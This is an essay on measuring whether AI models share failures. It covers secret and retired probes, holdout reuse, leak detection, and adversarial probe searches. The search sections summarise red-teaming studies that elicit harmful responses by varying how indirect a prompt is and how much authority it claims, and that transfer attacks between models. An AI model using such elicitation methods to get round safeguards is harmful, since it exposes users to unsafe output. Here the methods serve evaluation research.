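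The Ladder has a serious flaw for diversity testing because it tracks the best result so far, whereas a buyer needs to know about the version on sale. If a provider releases a new version that is much more like its rival, the Ladder will still show the old, better score. An evaluator could still use it to limit private feedback during development, then publish a separate result for the released model.

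The protection also weakens when one participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A diversity test would have to count a provider, its subsidiaries and its resellers as one participant.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a method that can answer questions about any version, including one that is worse than the last. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses an open practice set and a hidden set from the same source. An analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm does the following:

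1. It calculates the average on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the practice average, which the analyst could have calculated without help.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the hidden average with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

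An analyst whose practice results hold up on the hidden set learns almost nothing about that set. Only results that fail to hold up use the budget, and the noise prevents the analyst from working out the effect of any single hidden question.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data with random labels, where no method can be more than 50% accurate. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 practice records and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 attributes. It chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them. The combination then appeared to be over 63% accurate on an ordinary hidden set. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, though its answers could be off by as much as the 0.04 threshold.

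For a diversity test, the provider could measure its model's similarity to a rival on practice probes and ask the evaluator to confirm the result on secret ones. The share of probes that both models fail is an average, so Thresholdout can handle it directly. CAPA isn't an average, but the evaluator could check the observed agreement and the two accuracies separately and calculate CAPA from them.

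A test of realistic size is too small for the mathematical guarantee to apply. For 100 queries accurate to within 0.1, with a budget of ten and a 5% risk of error, the theorem requires about 14 million hidden probes. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these values for direct use, and their simulation worked with far less noise than the proof requires. An evaluator with a few thousand probes would be relying on empirical evidence of that kind, which nobody seems to have gathered for similarity scores.

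### How much to publish

Dwork and colleagues also prove a simpler result that applies to any kind of feedback. Suppose a test has probability $\beta$ of giving a misleading result for a version fixed in advance. If the provider first receives $b$ bits of feedback, which can take $2^b$ different forms, the probability of a misleading result for the version it then chooses is at most $2^b\beta$.

A pass-or-fail result gives one bit, while a score with three decimals can take about 1,000 values and so gives about 10 bits. If $\beta$ is 1 in 100,000, ten pass-or-fail results or a single three-decimal score raises the limit to about 1%. After two such scores, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. If the evaluator stops testing after the first pass, ten attempts have only eleven possible histories, and the limit stays near 1 in 9,000.

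A full table for 20 models has 190 pairwise scores, or up to 1,900 bits. Many of these bits are redundant, but a provider can still use the table to learn which rivals share its mistakes. If it changes one wrong answer in the 1,000-probe example, its CAPA falls by about 0.005 with every rival that gave the old answer and rises with every rival that gave the new one. The provider can see these changes by comparing two editions of the table.

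Rounding the scores would hide most of this. Chance moves the score by about 0.04, so a third decimal is useless to a buyer, but it helps a provider game the test. Publishing scores to the nearest 0.05, once per released model, would give buyers nearly all the information they can use.

### Testing each model once

An evaluator that stores every answer needs to expose its probes to each model only once, however many pairs it compares. The 66 image classifiers in the study by Mania and colleagues form 2,145 pairs. Testing each pair separately would mean sending out the probes 4,290 times instead of 66. Adding another model would allow 66 new comparisons with one more exposure. The evaluator can also correct the answer key or apply a new similarity measure without contacting any provider.

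For this to work, the evaluator has to record the exact model version and, if answers vary between attempts, collect several answers to each probe. Comparisons across time remain risky. A model tested in the pool's second year may have learned from questions that leaked in the first, while the older model's stored answers predate the leak. This would make the two models look more different than they are.

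### When to replace a probe

The simplest rule is to replace probes on fixed dates. LiveBench, a public test launched in 2024, takes questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its developers add and replace questions periodically, and by mid-2025 they had published several dated releases. A fixed schedule is easy to announce and check, but it does not account for how widely each probe has spread. The evaluator may discard a probe used once and keep one that 40 companies have seen. Questions about recent events also distort comparisons between models with different training cutoffs.

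In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object that constantly updating benchmarks takes a lot of work and makes progress hard to track. They would rather publish questions in a form that lets models answer them but not learn from them. The evaluator would release numbers that a reference model computes from each question and translate them into the internal format of the model under test. In a diversity test, translation errors could make several models appear to share failures, so the evaluator would first have to measure those errors.

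The risk that a probe has leaked depends more on how many companies have received it than on how long it has been in use. If each company that receives a pool of probes has a 1% chance of leaking it, which is a guess, the chance of at least one leak is 18% after 20 companies. The evaluator should count companies rather than tests, since a single diversity test may send a probe to a dozen companies. This count can't show whether a leak has happened.

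The evaluator can detect leaks by comparing a model's results on used probes with its results on unused ones from the same source. Suppose a model fails 10% of unused probes, and the evaluator has 1,000 of each kind. If the model has memorised the answers to half the used probes it would have failed, the comparison will detect the leak about 99% of the time. If it has memorised a fifth of them, the chance of detection is about a third. To catch a model that swaps one wrong answer for another, the evaluator has to compare how often models give the same wrong answer, as well as their accuracy.

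These rules work best together. The evaluator can retire probes after a set number of uses, or earlier if there are signs of a leak, and set an end date for questions whose subject matter will become outdated. It can then publish the retired probes for others to check.

### Keeping old and new results comparable

Replacing probes can change a similarity score even if the models stay the same. For example, two models might never fail an easy probe and fail a hard one half the time, independently of each other. The table shows their error consistency on different pools of 1,000 probes.

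| Pool | Accuracy of each model | Probes both fail | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy, 100 hard | 95% | 25 | 0.47 |
| 500 easy, 500 hard | 75% | 125 | 0.33 |
| All alike, each model fails 5% of the time | 95% | 2.5 | 0 |

The models fail independently on probes of equal difficulty, but mixing easy and hard probes makes the models look similar, because both fail only on the hard ones. The first and last pools have the same average accuracy but very different error consistency, so the evaluator has to match the two pools on both the average and the spread of difficulty.

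Exam boards face a related problem when they replace last year's questions. They keep some old questions, called anchors, in the new exam. If this year's candidates do as well on the anchors as last year's did, but worse on everything else, the new questions are probably harder, and the board adjusts the scores. This adjustment is called equating. In its linear form, a score $x$ on the new exam corresponds to

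$$y = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{new}})$$

on the old one. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation that the same group of candidates would get on each exam. Different groups usually take the two exams, so the board uses the anchors to estimate these values.

AI evaluators have an advantage because they can give the same model both the old and new probes. If two unchanged models have an error agreement of 0.6 on the old pool and 0.5 on the new one, any difference beyond chance must come from the probes. Evaluators can measure this change directly for several pairs of models and report old and new scores side by side during the changeover.

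Anchors are also the probes most likely to leak, because the evaluator uses them the longest. Suppose two models failed together on 5% of the anchors last year, and their successors fail together on 3% this year. The new models may be more reliable or less alike, or the anchors may have leaked. The evaluator can check for a leak by setting aside a random part of the original pool at the start and using it for the first time this year. If the new models also fail together on 3% of those probes, a leak is unlikely to explain the drop.

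Exam boards also limit how many candidates see each question, a practice called exposure control. This is harder in a diversity test, because two models can share a failure only on a probe that both answer. If each model gets a random half of the pool, any two models have only a quarter of it in common. To keep 1,000 probes in common, the evaluator would need to create a pool of 4,000 and give each model 2,000.

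### How many new probes it takes

The number of shared failures, which is much smaller than the number of probes, limits how well an evaluator can compare error agreement between pools. To tell agreement $p_1$ from $p_2$ with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each pool needs about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

shared failures. For 0.6 and 0.5, this is $7.85 \times 0.49/0.01$, or about 385. If both models fail together on 5% of probes, as in the running example, each pool needs about 7,700 probes. If they fail together on only 1%, it needs 38,500.

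A pool of 1,000 probes with 50 shared failures can reliably detect a change in error agreement only if it is about 0.28 or larger. Many tests of this size could therefore change substantially after a refresh without anyone being able to show it. Harder probes would produce more shared failures for the same effort, but the result would apply only to hard questions.

Writing enough new probes is expensive. If an expert charges $50 to write a probe and check its answer, 7,700 probes cost $385,000, and the evaluator has to pay that again each time it replaces the whole pool. Replacing a tenth of the pool at a time spreads the cost but leaves more old probes in use.

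Computer programs can generate some probes easily, especially when they can also calculate the correct answer, as in arithmetic or scheduling. However, a thousand versions of one question with different numbers provide much less information than a thousand separate questions. If the evaluator makes five variants of each question, and results on variants of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs 23,100 probes instead of 7,700. Generated variants are more useful as decoys, or for checking whether a model that answers an old question correctly can also answer a new version.

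Language models can write more varied questions, but McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* that such questions may favour or penalise particular models, often to an unknown extent. If one provider's model writes the probes, that provider's other models might score unusually well on them and so appear to fail differently from rival models. McGregor and colleagues suggest comparing models that may have benefited with models that had no part in writing the questions, and dropping the generated questions if the advantage is unfair.

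### How AILuminate replaces its prompts

MLCommons' safety test AILuminate already uses several of these methods, although it measures how often a single model gives hazardous answers, not diversity between models. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a practice set and a hidden official set of 12,000 prompts each, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime and privacy. Three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool, which makes them similar in difficulty without equating. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set and use them to look for overfitting.

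MLCommons has published 10% of the practice set and provides the rest on request. A developer can run the practice test with the same private grading system as the official test and see the result for each prompt. MLCommons says that after the official test, the developer gets only a grade report, without results for individual prompts. An overall grade and 12 hazard grades, each on a five-point scale, contain at most about 30 bits of information. If a model's official grade differs greatly from its practice grade, MLCommons will help the developer find out why. This process resembles Thresholdout, except that staff do the work of the algorithm.

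MLCommons' *Technical Users* page describes the 1,200 public prompts as a sample of the official test, but Ghosh and colleagues say they come from the practice set. The page's description is probably a mistake, because it would mean that a tenth of the hidden prompts are public.

Under the rules, the model that a company advertises must have the same weights, standing instructions and safety features as the one tested. The company must also label results from retired versions of the test as obsolete. A violation can lead to a permanent ban.

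In April 2026, MLCommons announced a plan to retire prompts according to their measured performance instead of the calendar. It will look for prompts that no longer distinguish between models, that nearly every model handles safely, or whose results have become correlated with those of other prompts. The plan draws on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. A common form of the theory gives the probability that a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly as

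$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. After each change, MLCommons will check the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and request new prompts to fill any gaps. It planned to build the first parts of the system during 2026.

A diversity test should not copy the rule of retiring probes that don't distinguish between models. A probe that every model fails would be retired under that rule, but it reveals a shared failure, which a diversity test is meant to detect. If the evaluator in the running example retired 20 of the 50 shared failures for this reason, error consistency would fall from 0.44 to 0.32 without any change in the models.

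Two other parts of the plan may weaken secrecy. MLCommons wants to accept prompts from volunteers and approved members of the public as well as paid suppliers, which would add variety, but more people would know some of the prompts. It also sends prompts through channels that providers have approved in advance, so that abuse filters don't block the prompts, but this identifies the evaluator to the provider, as a contract does.

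In BenchRisk, McGregor and colleagues gave AILuminate a longevity score of 75 out of 100, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 tests they assessed. MLCommons cites these figures to support its case and calls BenchRisk independent. But six of BenchRisk's eleven authors also helped write the AILuminate paper, which includes an early version of BenchRisk's questionnaire. McGregor and colleagues mark AILuminate as one of three tests that share authors with BenchRisk.

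The reviewers scored each test on its precautions, not on how long it stays useful. For each way a test could fail, they estimated a severity and gave credit for steps that reduce the risk. Unlimited repeat testing, for example, has a severity of 0.8. They estimated that restricting testing on demand makes this 70% less likely, so AILuminate received $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$ points before scaling. AILuminate's high score is believable because most of the other tests publish all their questions, but it depends on the reviewers' judgement.

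McGregor and colleagues also checked how quickly models caught up with human performance on seven of the tests. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with the second-highest longevity score, 52. They consider seven tests far too few to support a conclusion.

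## Searching for probes on which many models fail together

An evaluator can hide its probes well, replace them on time and still miss a rare failure. Suppose two medical models give the same dangerous answer to 6 in every 10,000 patient questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 55% chance of containing none of these cases, while a service that receives a million questions a day would get about 600 a day.

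A representative sample, drawn at random from the questions that models face in ordinary use, estimates how often they fail together. An adversarial search, which looks for questions on which they fail, can show that a shared failure exists. But the proportion of failures among its questions depends on how the evaluator searched, so it does not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

How often models all fail together depends heavily on the questions. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a deliberately hard test of web research, 244 of the 423 questions (58%) were missed by all five models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which asks everyday trivia questions, 4.2% were missed by all 30 models. The second test used six times as many models, which makes unanimous failure less likely, but the difficulty of the questions probably explains most of the gap.

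### What the search should reward

Let a panel have $m$ models, let $f_i(x)$ be model $i$'s answer to probe $x$, and let $y(x)$ be the correct answer. A search for identical shared failures tries to find probes with a high value of

$$S(x) = V(x)\,\max_{a \neq y(x)}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) = a].$$

$V(x)$ is 1 if the probe is valid and 0 if it isn't. The rest of the formula is the share of the panel that gives the most common wrong answer. If a model's answers vary between attempts, the evaluator can replace that model's 0 or 1 with the share of its attempts that gave answer $a$.

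Most automatic methods for comparing models look for disagreement rather than shared failures. Differential testing, which comes from software engineering, runs several programs on the same input and flags any difference between their outputs. Maximum discrepancy competition, also known as maximum differentiation competition, picks the inputs on which models disagree most. Researchers first used it on measures of image quality, according to *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026). *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applied it to eight language models to reduce the number of answers people had to grade.

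The table shows how the two kinds of search would score a valid probe on a panel of three models. Disagreement is the share of model pairs whose answers differ.

| The panel's answers | All three wrong? | Identical failure, $S$ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | No | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong | No | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All wrong, all different | Yes | 1/3 | 1 |
| All wrong, all the same | Yes | 1 | 0 |

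A search for disagreement gives the first and last rows the same score because it doesn't use an answer key. Not needing one is its main advantage, but an evaluator who wants to find cases like the last row has to know the correct answer independently of the models. If the models are backups for each other, the second column matters more than $S$.

Some searches avoid shared failures. *Ask-E* (2026) trains a model to write questions and tests them on two other models. The writer earns 1 point if exactly one of the two answers correctly, 0.2 if both do and −0.2 if neither does. This scoring suits a search for questions at the edge of what models can do, but it penalises questions that both models fail, which are the ones a diversity test most needs.

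### One search from start to finish

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a search that has most of the necessary parts. It looks for the failures of one model at a time, but an evaluator could adapt it to a panel by changing the score. For example, a search for errors in date calculations might use three freely downloadable models as its panel and go as follows:

1. A writer model proposes a probe, either on a topic the search hasn't covered or as a small variation on a question that has already caused failures. It might ask which date falls 90 days after 1 December 2027.
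2. The evaluator establishes the correct answer before the panel sees the question. Here a short program gives 29 February 2028. For a factual question, the evaluator would need a reliable document. Someone also checks that the wording allows only one answer.
3. The evaluator puts the question to each panel model several times. Suppose all three always answer 1 March, having overlooked the leap year.
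4. The evaluator scores the probe. In this case $S = 1$.
5. The search picks a promising probe, asks the writer for variations on it, and returns to step 2. It might try other leap years, other periods and the same sum inside a customer's letter.
6. When the budget runs out, the evaluator fixes the list of successful probes and puts it to models that took no part in the search. Only these answers count in a comparison of models.

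Step 5 has to divide a limited number of queries between probes that have worked and probes that the search has hardly tried. Huang and colleagues use a standard rule. If the search has tried $N(v)$ variations on probe $v$ and $E(v)$ of them caused failures, the rule picks the probe with the highest value of

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $u$ is the probe from which the writer derived $v$, and $\beta$ sets how much the search favours the unfamiliar. With $N(u) = 20$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a probe with six failures in ten tries scores 0.87, just ahead of a probe that failed to produce a failure in its only try. If the next variation on the first probe causes no failure, the search switches to the second. For a panel, the evaluator would replace the count of failures $E(v)$ with the sum of the $S$ scores.

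With GPT-5.2 as the writer, PROBELLM's average cost per test case was under $0.10 on every benchmark, though a panel would cost more. Secrecy is a bigger problem. OpenAI supplied both this writer and the web search, so it would have received every probe. An evaluator who wants the results to stay secret should run the writer and the panel on their own computers.

Huang and colleagues also group failures into patterns. They have a model describe each error, convert the question and the description into a list of numbers, and cluster failures with similar numbers. A language model then gets a few typical failures from each cluster and some borderline failures, each paired with the most similar question the tested model answered correctly. The pairs show where the weakness stops. In the date example, they would show that the panel calculates dates correctly in ordinary years.

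This search found 11 clusters of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 on existing benchmarks, and 10 for DeepSeek-v3.2, compared with 4. In the five models for which Huang and colleagues report the figure, between 32% and 51% of failures fitted no cluster. Each set of clusters comes from a single model's failures. To find patterns that several models share, an evaluator could pool their failures before clustering, then test all the models on every question in each cluster.

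As of December 2026, no published search appears to optimise directly for getting the same wrong answer from several models. *GPT-Red* (2026) comes fairly close. It trains a model to attack several others, and researchers then replayed that model's successful attacks on GPT versions that were not part of its training. Other projects write or collect questions first and keep those that several models miss, which selects for joint failure without searching for more of it.

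### Why searches collect bad probes

Wrong answer keys do more harm in a search than in an ordinary test, because they can make models that all gave the true answer appear to fail identically, and the search selects for identical failures. Human reviewers judged about 94% of PROBELLM's answers correct, which is good for automatically written questions but too low for this purpose. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 questions, 64 of them have wrong keys, and every model on the panel gives the true answer to 48 of those. If the models really do fail identically on 10 other questions, the search will find 58 apparent failures, 48 of which are errors in the key.

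Humanity's Last Exam shows how serious this can become. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from experts and rejected any question that leading models could answer. Reviewers checked the rest, but a wrong answer key would have helped a question pass the first filter. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. They passed only 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle whether the other 689 were valid.

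Eight models became 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate on the faulty questions after their wording or answers were corrected. Clearer wording may account for part of the gain, but errors in the questions or answers evidently caused many of the earlier failures. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which builds the Qwen models and so has an interest in the scores. But *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) supports the general finding. It closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam and found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible.

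A person therefore has to check the probes that the most models fail. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural knowledge, put 2,200 automatically written questions to four models, and all four missed 147 of them. Its developers treated unanimous failure as a sign that a question might be hard, ambiguous or invalid, and reviewed those questions by hand.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives examples of what such a review can find. Four models from different families were all marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. On one, all four gave an energy of 1,900 kJ per mole, which is the key's 11.44 kJ per gram in other units, so this failure should not worry a buyer. A buyer should worry about failures like the one on a rotation problem, which all four models set up the same way, getting 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

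Reviewers should also record why the models fail. Some of the hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* depend on court rulings issued after the models' training data ended. The models do fail together on these questions, but a newer model or one with access to a legal database may not fail on them.

Testing the discovered probes on outside models does not remove the bad ones, because a wrong answer key will make those models fail too. *AdversaBench* (2026) took 15 prompts that had defeated a small Llama model and tried them on a larger one. In a preliminary manual review, prompts with ambiguous or conflicting instructions were the most likely to defeat the larger model too. The paper treats this as a general weakness of models. But its judges disagreed most about failures to follow instructions, so some of those prompts may have had no clearly correct response.

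### What five models had in common

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, searched for harmful behaviour instead of wrong answers. They divided prompts into a 25-by-25 grid by how indirect the request was and how much authority the writer claimed. For each cell, they looked for the prompt that drew the most harmful response. Two language models graded every response for ten kinds of harm, and the worst grade counted.

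In the main experiments, each search had 15,000 queries. It found harmful behaviour from the small model Llama-3-8B in 370 cells, whereas random prompts found it in 30. The model behaved harmfully in nearly every cell that either method reached, but random prompts reached only 33 cells. The search's advantage was finding a much wider variety of failures.

A smaller experiment with 3,000 queries per search compared Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. All five gave harmful responses in 28 cells. Individual models did so in an average of 71 to 146 cells, depending on the model. If each model's failures were scattered independently across the whole grid, all five would almost never fail in the same cell. But each search filled less than 30% of the grid. If the searches could reach only the 193 cells in which at least one model failed, all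 five would fail together in about 8 cells by chance alone.

Munshi and colleagues also measured the overlap between searches for each pair of models, dividing the number of cells in both records by the number in either. The overlap ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. It was 0.48 to 0.55 among the three Claude models and highest between the Llama and Mistral models, which come from different companies. This again suggests that vendor names are a poor guide to which models overlap most, though the Llama and Mistral models also had the largest records and varied greatly between runs.

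These figures are weaker evidence of shared failures than they appear to be. Two models can fail in the same cell on different prompts and do different kinds of harm. The pairwise figures seem to count every cell the search filled, including those with only mildly bad responses. The searches also probably began with the same 100 prompts, which would make them more likely to fill the same cells. The published counts are also inconsistent, since 193 cells with at least one failure and 296 with none total 489, not 625.

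An evaluator could settle most of this by sending the best prompt from each cell to all five models. The result would still depend on which models were in the panel. In the main experiments, GPT-5-Mini never crossed the threshold for harmful behaviour, although the search reached 72% of its grid. If the panel had included GPT-5-Mini, there would probably have been no cell in which every model failed.

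### How selection distorts a comparison

In a hypothetical example, models A, B and C each fail 100 of 1,000 representative probes. Every pair fails together on 50, so no pair is more alike than any other. All three fail together on 35. The table shows what happens when an evaluator keeps only some of the probes.

| Probes kept | Errors: A, B, C | A and B both wrong | A and C both wrong | B and C both wrong |
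|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100, 100, 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The 50 that A and B both fail | 50, 50, 35 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| The 80 that at least two models fail | 65, 65, 65 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

On the 50 probes that A and B both fail, B looks useless as a backup for A, while C looks useful because it passes 15. A buyer would choose C, although B and C are equally good backups on the full set. C looks better only because the evaluator chose the probes using A and B but not C. A provider could exploit this by releasing its model after the search or keeping it out of the panel.

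Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the same kind of bias in accuracy tests. They used each of 18 models in turn to remove the easy questions from four language tests, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. Every model dropped several places when the filter used the same underlying model, except the weakest, which stayed last. The ranking also changed a lot with the choice of filter, and the strongest filters left mainly questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

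Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem when people wrote the questions. In two rounds of a public test called ANLI, writers tried to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. On their questions, most other models scored about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored well below that. These models are old and far smaller than today's, and the study measured accuracy, not similarity. But the bias comes from choosing questions by a model's errors, so there is little reason to think it would disappear with newer models.

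### Reducing the distortion

The most important remedy is to search for probes with one set of models and compare a different set. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, did this for a test of factual knowledge. They kept only questions that all five of their freely downloadable models had missed, then tested 15 commercial models. Because an evaluator can run downloadable models itself, the providers of the commercial models don't receive the probes until the final test. The two sets also need different origins, because a test model that shares a base model with a search model will look worse than it should, as happened in the experiments by Phang and colleagues.

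However, many probes found this way won't carry over to other models. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), attacks found on one model succeeded on others half as often on average, with large differences between pairs of models. They carried over better from safer models to less safe ones than the other way round. An evaluator that wants to find failures of strong models should therefore include strong models in the search panel.

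If no suitable outside models exist, the evaluator can rotate the panel. Selecting probes that any two of the three models fail, as in the table's last row, affects all three equally. However, each pair then shares 77% of its errors instead of half, and a fourth model would still have an unfair advantage. A stricter rule is to compare each pair only on probes from searches that used neither model. Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering with a varied group of models, but warn that this would cost much more and still select too many questions with disputed answers.

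Testing the models on new variants of each probe the search found corrects for joint failures that were due to chance. Suppose the search selects 50 probes on which models A and B both failed. Both always fail on 30 of them, and on the other 20 each fails half the time, independently and at random. If the evaluator asks the 50 again, the models will fail together on about 35. The original count overstated the overlap because the search selected probes on which both models happened to fail. New variants also show whether the models share a general weakness or fail only on a particular wording. The evaluator should write the variants before seeing any answers and keep all the valid ones, since discarding those that the models get right would reintroduce the bias.

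The evaluator should report results from the search separately from those from the representative sample. If a sample of 1,000 probes already contains 50 shared failures, adding 50 more found by the search raises the apparent rate of shared failure from 5% to 9.5%, even though the models haven't changed.

A search can still help to estimate the rate of a rare failure. Suppose the search in the medical example finds that both models give the same dangerous answer to questions of a certain type. The evaluator could check how common that type is among patients' real questions, then test both models on a random sample of that type. If 2 in 1,000 questions are of that type, and the models share the failure on 60 out of 200 sampled, the overall rate is about $0.002 \times 0.3$, or 6 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of patients' questions would need to include many thousands for the same precision.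 The estimate of 6 in 10,000 is a minimum, because the search may have missed other types of question on which the models share the failure.

### When a model writes or grades the probes

The choice of writer model can change which tested models look strong. Huang and colleagues repeated their search with two other writers, a Claude model from Anthropic and a Llama model from Meta. The table shows each tested model's average failure rate across four benchmarks.

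| Tested model | Questions by Claude | Questions by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini scores ten points higher than DeepSeek on questions written by Claude, but no higher on those written by Llama. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the broad pattern is the same for both writers, and that Llama's questions expose more failures. But Llama's questions may only appear to expose more failures because Llama, the weaker writer, produces more wrong answer keys. Having people check both writers' keys would show whether this is the reason.

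FACTS illustrates a subtler bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, supplied a provisional answer to each question, and the filter counted a downloadable model as correct if it gave the same answer. If Gemini and one of the five downloadable models gave the same wrong answer, the filter therefore marked it correct and discarded the question. Three people later checked each remaining question and could correct Gemini's mistakes, but they could not recover questions the filter had already removed. The procedure thus tends to remove the mistakes that Gemini shares with other models, which a diversity test involving Gemini would need to find.

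There is only weak evidence that models score better on questions they helped to produce. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used one group of models to build a test of secure programming and a separate group to build 40 more scenarios. It found no systematic advantage for either group over models that had built neither set. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compared 15 models from families that had helped to filter its questions with three from families that hadn't. The first group scored higher, but the paper attributes this to the Claude and GPT models, which have a reputation for safety, and three models are too few for a reliable control group. Both studies compared scores, but a model that writes questions could affect which models appear to fail together without changing their scores. Comparing shared failures across *AutoBaxBuilder*'s two sets of scenarios would test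 this.

A search will miss any misconception that the grader shares with the panel. It will also produce false alarms if it gets credit whenever the grader reports a failure, because it will learn to find questions that confuse the grader. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to ask questions about photographs that another model would get wrong. They rewarded it only for valid questions that caused failures, gave larger rewards for unfamiliar kinds of question, and penalized invalid questions.

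Jain and colleagues evaluated the results with a separate grader, Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with people on 80% of judgements about whether a question was valid and 75% about whether the answer was wrong. That may be adequate for comparing search methods, but it leaves too much doubt about any single find. In PROBELLM's human check, the grader agreed with people every time, but its task was easier because it only had to compare each response with a reference answer.

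## How the definition of independence changes the result

An evaluator could have secret, representative probes and a perfect answer key and still not know whether two models are unusually alike. To judge whether the models share too many failures, the evaluator also has to know how many failures two independent models would share. That number comes from the null model, the assumption about how independent models behave. Error consistency and CAPA both assume that a model is equally likely to fail on every probe. Real questions differ in difficulty, and this alone can make independent models look similar, as the pools of easy and hard probes showed.

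### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who could all write a program from the same specification. For each input $x$, let $q(x)$ be the share of them whose program would fail on it. If a customer picks two programs at random and runs both on a random input, the chance that a given program fails is the average of $q$. The chance that both fail is the average of $q^2$:

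$$P(\text{both fail}) = \overline{q^2} = \bar q^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(q).$$

Independence would give only the first term, $\bar q^{\,2}$. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose a program has a 0.02 chance of failing on each input in one half of the inputs, and a 0.18 chance in the other half. It fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two such programs fail together at a rate of

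$$0.5 \times 0.02^2 + 0.5 \times 0.18^2 = 0.0164,$$

whereas uniform difficulty would give $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Nobody has to copy anything to produce the extra failures.

A more uneven spread of difficulty can explain much more of the overlap. In the running example, the two models share 50 failures, five times the 10 expected by chance. Suppose each model fails half the time on 200 hard probes and never fails on the other 800. Two models that fail independently on each probe will then share 50 failures on average, so difficulty could account for all of the apparent excess. An evaluator with answers from only two equally accurate models can't rule this out, because for any overlap above chance, some spread of difficulty would produce it.

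Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting in one hypothetical population, whose programs fail on average once in 5,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. With the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it fails only about a hundred times less often, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of the five needed under independence. On any input that more than half the population gets wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

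The theory assumes that both programs come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs written by different methods and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. If the half of the inputs that is hard for one method is easy for the other, the programs in the example fail together at a rate of $0.02 \times 0.18 = 0.0036$, well below the 0.01 for independent programs. A backup model is therefore more useful if it tends to fail on different inputs from the main model.

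### The missile programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the simplest null model. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them. A test of that size can miss rare faults. The worst program, which later failed 9,656 times in a million, had about a one-in-seven chance of passing.

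They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while the published failure rates imply about 127 such cases if the programs fail independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

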